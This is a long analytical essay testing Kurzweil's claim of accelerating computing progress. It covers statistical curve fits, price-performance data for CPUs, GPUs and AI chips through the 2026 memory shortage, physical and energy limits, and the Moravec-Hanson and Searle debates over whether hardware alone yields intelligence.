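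Tuomi made a mistake of his own that favoured his side. He wrote that a price falling by 32 percent a year takes about 30 months to halve, when it takes about 22. He probably used the formula for growth, since something that grows by 32 percent a year does double in 30 months. But when a price falls by 32 percent, a dollar buys 47 percent more. His figure implies that twenty doublings of what a dollar buys would take 50 years, instead of 36.

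### Testing the shape of the curve

All of these disputes rely partly on judging a line by eye. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the trends statistically in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series compiled by Koh and Magee, which cover information storage, information transmission and computation speed, each measured in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only the best performance achieved by a given date, so gaps in the data on ordinary machines don't matter much.

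They fitted a family of curves that includes exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and the basic rate of growth. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero. The fitted λ was negative in all six series, by more than chance would explain, so Nagy and colleagues rejected ordinary exponential growth for each of them.

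The rejection supports Kurzweil's claim that growth was faster later in the record than earlier, but it leaves open how the change came about. Three kinds of curve fit about equally well:

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | What it implies for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (negative λ) | Shrinks by a fixed amount each year | Infinite performance at a definite date |
| Double exponential (Kurzweil's) | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year | Ever faster growth, but never infinite |
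| Two exponentials joined together | Drops once, then stays the same | Steady growth at the later rate |

Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Two joined exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to pick a best curve. The curves stay close together over the years with data and move far apart when extended by a few decades, so the test can't help much with forecasts that far ahead.

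Although the joined exponentials scored best, Nagy and colleagues expected them to predict poorly, because once a model allows the trend to change, nothing in it rules out another change. They also refused to treat the dates of the breaks as technological revolutions, explicitly disagreeing with Nordhaus. For computing, Nordhaus has the better case. Historians already knew that electronic computers with stored programs appeared in the 1940s, so he didn't have to infer a revolution from a bend in the data. But the arrival of these computers doesn't explain why storage and transmission also accelerated.

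The early data are also a problem for the test. Koh and Magee had taken most of their computing data from Moravec, whose figures show far steeper pre-war growth than Nordhaus's. If Nordhaus is right, the early part of the line should be flatter, so a plain exponential would fit even worse and a single break would fit better. The series for storage and transmission are a separate check on whether information technology accelerated, but they can't show how fast computing improved before the war.

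Nagy and colleagues doubt that such growth can last. If the hyperbola is the right curve, the trend must break down, because no machine can be infinitely fast. The estimated dates for reaching infinity are too uncertain to be useful. Kurzweil's curve avoids this problem, though Nagy and colleagues point out that some equations in his 2005 book also have solutions that become infinite at a definite date. Physics limits growth in either case, and money might run out first. They cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

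The faster growth accelerates, the sooner it should reach whatever limits exist, so the evidence for Kurzweil's law is also a reason to doubt that the law will hold for long.

### A trend without a cause

None of these fits explains why computing improved. A forecast that extends a trend without a causal explanation can still be accurate, and is sometimes the best available. But it is hard to tell a trend that will last from one that happened by luck. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested a way to do this in *Non-causal models* (2012).

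We can test such a prediction by imagining other ways history could plausibly have gone. If a realistic change would alter the past trend, and so the prediction, but not what actually happens next, the trend was probably poor evidence about the future. The same is true if a change would alter the outcome but not the trend. Armstrong's example is someone who believes that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. An asteroid could have hit Europe in between. Or a figure like Luther could have appeared in 1217 and died at the stake, with the rest of history much the same. A defender will object that the prediction obviously assumed printing presses, literate townspeople and no asteroids. In making that objection, the defender starts to specify which causes matter, which improves the model.

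Kurzweil's law does badly on this test. It draws on the history of life as well as technology, so Armstrong could imagine different dates for asteroid impacts or a volcanic catastrophe that wiped out early humans. His examples from computing are more relevant here. If Babbage had finished his machines for the British government, the computer age might have started much sooner. Without Alan Turing and the Second World War, it might have started later. Either change would alter the curve's shape and the law's date for human-level AI, but not how hard the brain is to imitate. The wartime example is especially damaging because Nordhaus's break occurs during the war.

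Armstrong then tried to imagine changes to history that would have stopped Moore's law. He considered Intel going bankrupt early, nobody discovering how to print circuits with light, and nobody thinking of some important use for computers. None of these would clearly have stopped the doublings. He concluded that Moore's law was resilient and Kurzweil's wasn't, but admitted that the test was very informal and subjective.

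Readers raised two objections. One was that the test only measures how much data there is, since Moore's law had already lasted about 25 doublings and the grander theories rest on a handful of events. The other was that Armstrong had been too lenient with Moore's law because he didn't test it against an asteroid impact. He answered that he had judged each theory by the kind of event it claimed to cover. Kurzweil's trend had supposedly survived mass extinctions, so it should survive another. Moore's law had to survive recessions, and it had. He did allow that a worldwide communist takeover might have stopped Moore's law, because communist countries didn't seem to have had an equivalent of their own.

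According to Armstrong, nobody can name the change that would break Moore's law because nobody really knows what causes it. If so, the result has a deeper problem, because a trend can pass the test when people understand it too poorly to see how it might fail. A better-understood trend might do worse on the test and still be more useful, since a forecaster could check whether its causes were still operating.

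### What made exponential growth possible

Engineers understand some of the causes of this growth. A chip consists of a vast number of nearly identical parts, and a manufacturer can fit twice as many into the same area by shrinking each one to about 71 percent of its length and width (0.71 × 0.71 is about one half). The manufacturer can then repeat this step for the next generation of chips. Few other technologies allow this. Six doublings in fuel economy would take a car from about 25 miles per gallon of petrol to about 1,600, but a car has no part that engineers can keep halving to achieve this.

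For about thirty years, shrinking transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors so that the power used per unit of area stayed the same. Clock speeds rose from about 5 million ticks a second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. Then they levelled off at around 3.5 billion, because very small transistors leak current and the chips produced more heat than Dennard's rules predicted. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip.

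A faster chip helps little if the rest of the computer can't keep up or the program can't use the extra cores. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, even a thousand cores can't make it ten times faster. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, matters much less when a program does the same work on many separate pieces of data, because a thousand cores can then handle close to a thousand times as much data in the same time. Growth in computing power since clock speeds levelled off has therefore depended on people having work of this kind.

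Someone also has to pay for new chip factories. By one rule of thumb, the cost of a factory has doubled about every four years, so if chips sell for the same price, each new generation needs a market about twice as large as the last. Sales of a new product often grow exponentially at first, because every user shows it to others. Sales slow once most people who want the product have it, and the industry then needs a new product or a new group of buyers. This is close to Tuomi's point about special economic conditions, and it limits Kurzweil's second loop in a way that his equations leave out.

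Each of these causes can fail while the others continue. For example, clock speeds stopped rising although transistors kept shrinking. Knowing the causes also makes some possibilities that seemed harmless look like real threats to the trend. Weaker demand for computers is one, because demand pays for the factories.

Kurzweil would say that the industry gets around such obstacles by changing technology, as it has several times. The history partly supports him, but his first feedback loop played little part in the early changes. Engineers developed the vacuum tube for telephones and radio, decades before anyone built an electronic computer, and Bell Laboratories invented the transistor while looking for a better amplifier for the telephone network. Computers didn't help design either one. Other industries happened to have produced what computing needed, and the law doesn't guarantee that the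 next replacement will be ready when no more transistors fit on a flat chip.

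## Has computing gone on getting cheaper since 2000, and can it continue?

Computing has kept getting cheaper since 2000, but more slowly than in the 1990s, when by Nordhaus's figures the price of a computation halved about once a year. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Published doubling times for price-performance since 2000 range from under one year to more than twenty, mostly because people measured different things. In 2026 a shortage raised the prices of chips already on the market, and a dollar spent on many of them bought less computation than it had a year earlier.

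### The measured rates

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the economists Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's price series to 2022. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, they combined chip prices with scores on SPEC, the family of benchmarks Nordhaus had used for his newest machines. They also covered GPUs, the graphics processors that AI developers now rely on. Their rates are base-ten logarithms, so a decline printed as 19.5 percent a year is a fall of about 36 percent.

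In a 2015 review, later updated, AI Impacts found that the price-performance of computing had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. It found that growth was slower for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, at a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to produce a tenfold gain.

The newest series comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025 and shows performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year after inflation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives that rate.

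Other people have kept adding the best new chips to Kurzweil's chart. One version covers 128 years and shows a 10²¹-fold gain, an average of one doubling every 1.8 years. That average includes the doubtful decades before 1945.

The doubling times below follow from the published rates.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four tests | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
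| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four tests | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four tests | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
| AI Impacts | Several older datasets | about 1990–2015 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware | about 2011–2017 | 3 to 4.8 years |
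| Epoch AI | AI chips, average dollar spent | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil's chart, extended | Best machines | 128 years | 1.8 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | Extrapolation | 2023 | 11 months |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in prices didn't slow until the mid-2010s, but their own price figures don't support this. The doubling time for CPUs more than doubled after 2005, and even with GPUs added to the index, prices fell only about half as fast from 2005 to 2015 as they had before. Their conclusion fits speed better than price, since CPUs kept improving at much the same pace until about 2015 on tests that measure the total work a chip does.

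### Why the rates disagree

The 21-year figure for CPUs is an average of four tests that gave very different results. Two measure throughput, the number of tasks a chip finishes in a given time, and on these the doubling time after 2015 was six to seven years. The other two measure how long a single task takes, and on one of them the cost of computing rose by about 15 percent a year. Extra cores improve throughput much more than they speed up single tasks, and AI programs depend mainly on throughput, so the average understates the progress relevant to the argument about AI.

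Coyle and Hampton also had to guess how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs. They assumed 1 percent in 2006. The doubling time for all chips after 2015 is about 16 years if that share grew by 10 percent a year, and 3.6 years if it grew by 30 percent a year.

Epoch's figure is for the average dollar spent on AI chips, whereas the extended versions of Kurzweil's chart show only the best machines, leaving out thousands of slower ones, including nearly everything Intel has made in the past fifteen years. The gap between best and average can be large. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10¹².

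Part of that gap arises because Epoch priced the two companies' chips differently. Google designs the TPU for its own data centres, so Epoch counted what Google pays its manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips it counted what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high margin. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for a TPU. Epoch also used a single price for most chips throughout the period, so its series doesn't reflect later changes in those prices.

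The choice of dates also matters, because growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of about two years instead of 1.7. A longer comparison suggests that 1.7 is about right. Nvidia's GB300, which reached customers in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, which works out to one doubling every 1.7 years.

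Epoch took speeds from manufacturers' specifications, while Coyle and Hampton used timed programs for CPUs. The specifications give peak speeds, which can understate progress if software and memory improve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of peak speed therefore grew nearly 1.8-fold.

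Nvidia's marketing relies on this difference. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that the company claimed its new Vera Rubin system produces a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, for about a tenth of what they cost on the older GB200. This is a seller's claim about one kind of work, and a tenfold gain in tokens per dollar is not the same as a tenfold gain in operations per dollar.

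### One chip, four speeds

The number format can change the result more than any of these choices. Shorter numbers let a chip fit more multipliers into the same space and move less data for each operation. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Neural networks often work well with short numbers, but many scientific simulations don't.

Nvidia's H100, for which Epoch puts the 2023 price at $30,000, is a good example:

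| Arithmetic | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Per $1,000 | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 16-bit, dedicated circuits | 989 | 33 | 15 |
| 8-bit, dedicated circuits | 1,979 | 66 | 30 |
| 8-bit, counting skipped zeros | 3,958 | 132 | 59 |

In the last row, half the numbers in one of the tables being multiplied are zero, and Nvidia's figure includes the multiplications that the chip can skip. The same $30,000 chip is 59 times as fast in the last row as in the first. That is almost six doublings, or ten years of progress at Epoch's rate. The RTX 5080, which can also do 4-bit arithmetic, is sixteen times as fast at 4 bits as at 32.

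Epoch removed part of this effect by multiplying speed by the number of bits. The H100 then scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. But the dedicated circuits still score more than seven times as high as the general-purpose ones. Epoch's series therefore counts a shift to dedicated circuits as progress, but not a shift to shorter numbers. Excluding shorter numbers is probably too strict for AI if an 8-bit model works as well as a 16-bit one.

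People who compare chips often mix these figures up. In an online debate in 2023, one participant listed the RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, at 83 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 at 3,958 trillion, which would give the H100 2.5 times as many operations per dollar. But 83 trillion is the gaming card's 32-bit speed. Another participant pointed out that its 8-bit speed is 1,321 trillion if operations skipped because of zeros are counted, as they are in the H100's figure. On that basis, the gaming card gives more than six times as many operations per dollar as the H100. Companies still bought H100s, largely because H100s have more and faster memory and work better in large groups.

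### Is growth still faster than exponential?

That debate was mainly about Kurzweil's claim that doubling times keep shrinking. The measurements mostly show them getting longer. No measured series that starts after 2005 doubles as fast as Nordhaus's did between 1985 and 2006.

The participant who defended the accelerating curve answered, as Kurzweil would, that every technology slows down before another replaces it. Estimates of two or three years per doubling might describe only the GPU, and a new technology could restore the longer-term trend. From 2023 to 2030, an ordinary exponential implied roughly a tenfold gain in price-performance, while the accelerating curve implied something closer to a thousandfold gain.

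The main new evidence was AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that can do 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. It seemed to be on trend on Kurzweil's chart. A critic asked how well the curve would have predicted past data, and the formula Kurzweil published in 2001 allows a rough check. It gives 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000 and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ by the middle of 2023, an increase of 22.5 doublings. The RX 7600 provides 7.9 × 10¹³ per $1,000, only 15 doublings above the formula's figure for 2000.

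The card is therefore almost 200 times below Kurzweil's formula. On a chart where each division is a factor of 100, that gap is only slightly more than one division, so the card can look as if it is on the line. Fifteen doublings in 23 years, at about 1.6 years each, is still very fast, but an ordinary exponential would produce the same growth. The comparison also favors Kurzweil, because the RX 7600 was among the cheapest sources of 32-bit arithmetic at the time.

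Other critics objected that nobody had given a theoretical reason for a double exponential, and that engineers can't make transistors smaller than atoms. The defender replied that price-performance also depends on price, so if demand for AI leads to mass production, chips could become much cheaper even if they hardly get faster. This could still prove right over a decade, but in 2026 rising demand made chips more expensive.

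### The end of constant-power scaling

CPUs improved more slowly after about 2005 because Dennard's method of shrinking transistors without making chips hotter had stopped working. The arithmetic behind it starts from the power a transistor uses to switch on and off:

power per transistor = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If engineers shrink every part of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width, its capacitance (the charge needed for each volt) and its voltage both fall to about 0.7 of what they were, and it can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power use is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the chip uses about the same power as before, even though each transistor switches 1.4 times as often.

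This worked only if the voltage fell with each generation. But a transistor that turns on at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is off, and by about 2004 engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor's power is multiplied by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about one, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Even at an unchanged clock speed, it would use 40 percent more.

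Manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel instead. That favoured GPUs, which apply each instruction to many pieces of data, over CPUs, which devote much of their area and energy to fetching and scheduling instructions. Researchers began to use GPUs widely for machine learning around 2010. Google then designed its TPU specifically to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that make up neural networks. A single instruction in such a chip can start hundreds of multiplications. Google has rented TPUs to outside customers since 2018, as Coyle and Hampton note.

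Nvidia's P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GPU in its GB300 has 208 billion, or 13.6 times as many for 5.5 times the price. Transistors per dollar therefore rose only 2.5-fold in nine years, a doubling time of almost seven years. Epoch's measure of performance per dollar rose 37-fold, so a factor of about 15 came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. These figures use selling prices, and manufacturing costs per transistor may have fallen faster while Nvidia's margin grew.

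Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that flat chips would reach their limits by 2019 and that computers would then use three-dimensional circuits built from molecules, preferably carbon nanotubes. He was right that flat chips would run into trouble, although constant-power scaling ended about fifteen years before his date. But in 2026 the fastest AI chips still do their arithmetic on flat silicon, and nanotube processors remain a laboratory technology.

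Chipmakers have used the third dimension mainly for memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of ordinary silicon memory chips placed next to the processor. Stacking processors is harder because the heat from each layer has to escape through the others, and much of the stack might have to stay switched off at any moment.

Some people who extend Kurzweil's chart count the moves from CPUs to GPUs, and then to chips such as the TPU, as changes of technology. Kurzweil's own list of five technologies put all integrated circuits under one heading, and by that definition the sixth technology is late. If every redesign counts as a new technology, a change will always seem to have arrived on time, which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

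### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025 many people in the industry expected chip prices to fall. Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud bills, predicted a sharp decline within a few quarters, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. Cast AI had found an H100 rental that cost 88 percent less in September 2025 than in January 2024.

The hourly price of renting an H100 GPU on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and also arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but has a stake in it.

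SemiAnalysis's explanation starts with the price of memory. By early 2026, contract prices for the two main kinds of working memory in AI servers were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some data centre operators then delayed or cancelled purchases because the servers no longer seemed profitable, which held back supply while demand from AI companies was growing. SemiAnalysis reports that by March it was nearly impossible to find an available H100.

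Memory makers couldn't expand quickly enough. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide revenue from DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. That implies an average price about 4.5 times as high. Kurzweil's second feedback loop relies on such spending to make computing cheaper, but here spending rose years before new factories could open.

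The price rises reduced the amount of computation a dollar could buy on the same chip:

| Chip and type of price | Earlier price | Later price | Change in computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year rental, per hour | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | −28% |
| H100, rental on demand from Nebius, per hour | $3.85 | $4.50 (October 2026) | −14% |
| B200, rental on demand from Nebius, per hour | $7.15 | $8.50 (October 2026) | −16% |
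| RTX PRO 6000, purchase | $8,565 (March 2025) | $16,000 (August 2026) | −46% |

The prices charged by Nebius, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Those for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, come from The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the loss slightly smaller.

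Some estimates are much higher. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that since January 2026 rents had risen by about 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The firm used another company's data, and other accounts of the same data give different percentages, so only the fact that rents rose is reliable.

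Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that rise comes from a change in the chips on offer. The group includes the RTX 5090, which wasn't yet on sale in October 2024, and the expensive B200 and B300. Rents for the oldest group, GPUs from before 2020, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 over the same period.

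Buyers of new hardware probably still got more computing power for their money. Morgan Stanley estimated that a Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, would cost about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The research firm Bernstein thought this estimate used outdated memory prices and put the cost at $9.1 million, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein also estimated that the rack's peak speed was 3.5 times that of the Blackwell generation.

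At $7.8 million, the new rack would provide about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar as a GB300 rack, and at $9.1 million about 1.5 times. Bernstein expects large shipments in 2027, roughly two years after those of the GB300. On that schedule, computing per dollar would double every 2.4 to 3.2 years, compared with Epoch's 1.7 years. These figures are based on analysts' estimates of prices and peak speeds, made before most of the racks had shipped.

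Computation per dollar therefore fell in 2026 for several widely used chips, though it probably kept rising from one generation of chips to the next. Nobody has yet combined these two changes into an average for the year. Epoch's 49 percent figure doesn't show whether that average rose or fell, because its sales data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the price rises.

The shortage may last. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects DRAM prices to rise by another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 and then more slowly throughout 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory and flash storage at 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The second figure is hard to believe, because Bernstein estimates that memory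 and storage make up about a third of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack and about a quarter of the cost of a data centre full of them.

Even a severe shortage changes a forecast of decades only slightly. If the price of computation doubles and then resumes its fall, the crossing date comes about two doubling times later, one for the price rise and about one for the progress lost in the meantime. At Epoch's rate, this is a delay of between three and four years.

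### How much cheaper can computing get?

The processor that does the arithmetic now makes up a small share of an AI chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips cost about $52 billion in 2025, of which processors accounted for only 13 to 14 percent. High-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component costs since 2024. Epoch's figures for AI chip sales add up to about $196 billion for 2025. If the two datasets cover roughly the same chips, the processors cost less than 4 percent of what buyers paid.

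Cheaper transistors would therefore hardly reduce the price of a chip. They could still improve price-performance if manufacturers put more of them on each processor, provided that memory kept up and the power supply was sufficient. Competition could also help, since much of the selling price is margin. But halving the price of every chip would only double price-performance, and competition could not halve prices many times.

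Memory already limits many AI programs. An H100 chip can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. If a program uses each number for just one multiplication and one addition, the chip does 3.4 trillion operations a second, a third of 1 percent of its peak. A language model that serves one user at a time works roughly like this, because it rereads most of its stored numbers for every token. A faster processor with the same memory would speed it up very little. Operators get around the problem by serving many users together, so that each number read from memory is used for all of them.

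The redesigns that have greatly raised performance since 2016 will also be hard to repeat. Engineers can move work from general-purpose circuits to dedicated ones only once. They have shortened the numbers used in AI from 32 bits to 4, halving the length three times, and can halve it only twice more before each number is a single bit.

Energy sets a firmer limit. According to Bernstein's figures, as Bu gives them, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $7.9 billion a year in depreciation and $1.3 billion in electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips and buildings became free but the energy used per operation stopped falling, the electricity bill would keep computation from getting more than about seven times cheaper. This is less than three doublings, or about five years at Epoch's rate. Going further would require less energy per operation or cheaper electricity.

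Physics leaves room for computers to use less energy per operation. A Vera Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts and, by Bernstein's estimate, performs 2.52 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so each operation takes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly 30 million times less. But a single multiplication involves many bits. If it erases a thousand of them, the possible gain is about 30,000-fold. Practical circuits also need to stay well above the minimum, or random heat would flip their switches. If they need a hundred times the minimum, the gain shrinks to about 300-fold, or eight doublings.

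The figures of a thousand and a hundred are round guesses, and a different design could change both. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, but it needs more operations and more memory to get the same result.

Some people who extend Kurzweil's chart expect the trend to continue for another twenty years. At its average rate, computation would become about 2,000 times cheaper in that time. If electricity prices stay the same, energy per operation would have to fall almost 300-fold even if the chips cost nothing, and that is nearly all of the practical gain estimated above.

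## Does enough hardware bring intelligence?

The argument's fifth premise is that human-level AI follows soon after the hardware arrives. Moravec's main evidence for this came from the history of AI research. He thought the field had stalled when its computers stopped getting faster and recovered when they sped up again.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while the typical AI program went on running at about 1 MIPS. These are the machines in Moravec's account, with the 1970s price from Moravec's recollections of 2004:

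| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1998 supercomputer | Somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About a million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
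| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

AI laboratories began with the largest computers of the day. Then the first translation and reasoning programs disappointed their sponsors, and military funding dried up at the end of the Vietnam War. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but more groups were sharing it. As computing got cheaper, the field therefore bought less expensive machines and more of them, but hardly any faster ones. By 1990 machines were cheap enough that researchers had no reason to buy cheaper ones, and speed finally rose, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, or nine doublings in eight years.

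Results improved as machines got faster. Mobile robots couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but in the 1990s they were driving across the country. At around 10 MIPS, programs became good at reading printed text, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

### Cause or coincidence?

The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but the evidence is only one slow period followed by one fast one, and computing power wasn't the only thing that changed in the 1990s. The speech recogniser Sphinx II, for example, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with an extra 100 MIPS of special circuits, and it used statistical tables trained on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. The hardware, the method and the data improved together, so its success can't show which mattered most. Moravec would say that the method needed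 the hardware, which is plausible because learning from examples takes far more computation than applying rules already written.

His example of the program EQP separates the two better. In 1996, EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS, the proof would have taken almost five years. McCarthy was right that a slow computer eventually finishes, but hardly anyone in 1980 would have committed a laboratory's shared computer for five years to a program that might find nothing.

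Computer chess is the closest thing to a control group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess escaped the hardware freeze. Chess programs improved throughout the decades when Moravec thought the rest of AI was standing still. This is decent evidence that better hardware led to progress, at least in chess.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson thought chess was a biased example. Moravec's best cases were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they already believed processing power was the bottleneck there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the bottleneck was a program's store of knowledge. If they were right, progress on those problems would not necessarily follow the speed of computers.

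Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to capture intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he still thought computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of 1998.

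Hanson also asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, a government could speed up AI by firing nearly all researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it is the fastest computer available to anyone in the field, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a fast one before 1990. Moravec replied in part that some laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors, but in half a dozen attempts he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from one, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

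He also calculated the effect of firing researchers. He assumed that 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 times the baseline | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

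Moravec didn't believe the last row, because he thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in fourteen years. That is a sensible answer, but it changes his theory by making progress depend on the number of experiments as well as the speed of the machines. The model doesn't include how many experiments human-level AI requires. Hanson noted this gap, and added that if hiring more people could shorten research to any length of time, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

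Moravec expected the number of experiments to be manageable because of evolution. He estimated that natural selection had produced human intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting every animal that failed, and thought engineers had already repeated much of that work. But 10¹⁸ is a huge number, and one engineering experiment may achieve more or less than one survival experiment, so the estimate makes success seem possible without indicating when it would happen.

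Włodzisław Duch, a computational intelligence researcher, gave Japan's fifth-generation project as a counterexample in the same commentaries. The project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make each second, and not much came of it. He also listed problems he didn't expect speed to solve, such as representing complex knowledge and common sense. Moravec replied that most people in AI still underestimated scale. He said a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, while the computers of early AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. That shortfall explains why early AI failed, but a large enough computer could still fail without the right program.

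### Speed and understanding

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in 1999. He accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about the growth of computing power and about what computers would be able to do, but denied that any of it would give a computer understanding or consciousness.

Searle asked readers to imagine a man who can't play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up and passes back other symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess. He doesn't, and Searle argued that a computer running the same rules understands no more than he does, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. Faster hardware only lets the computer look things up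 faster.

Kurzweil replied with an argument about gradual replacement. People already have implants that do the work of parts of the ear, so surgeons might one day replace the brain piece by piece, and it is hard to say which replacement would end consciousness. Searle agreed that some other material might produce consciousness if it had the same causal powers as neurons. But that would mean the material matters, whereas Kurzweil had claimed that only the software matters.

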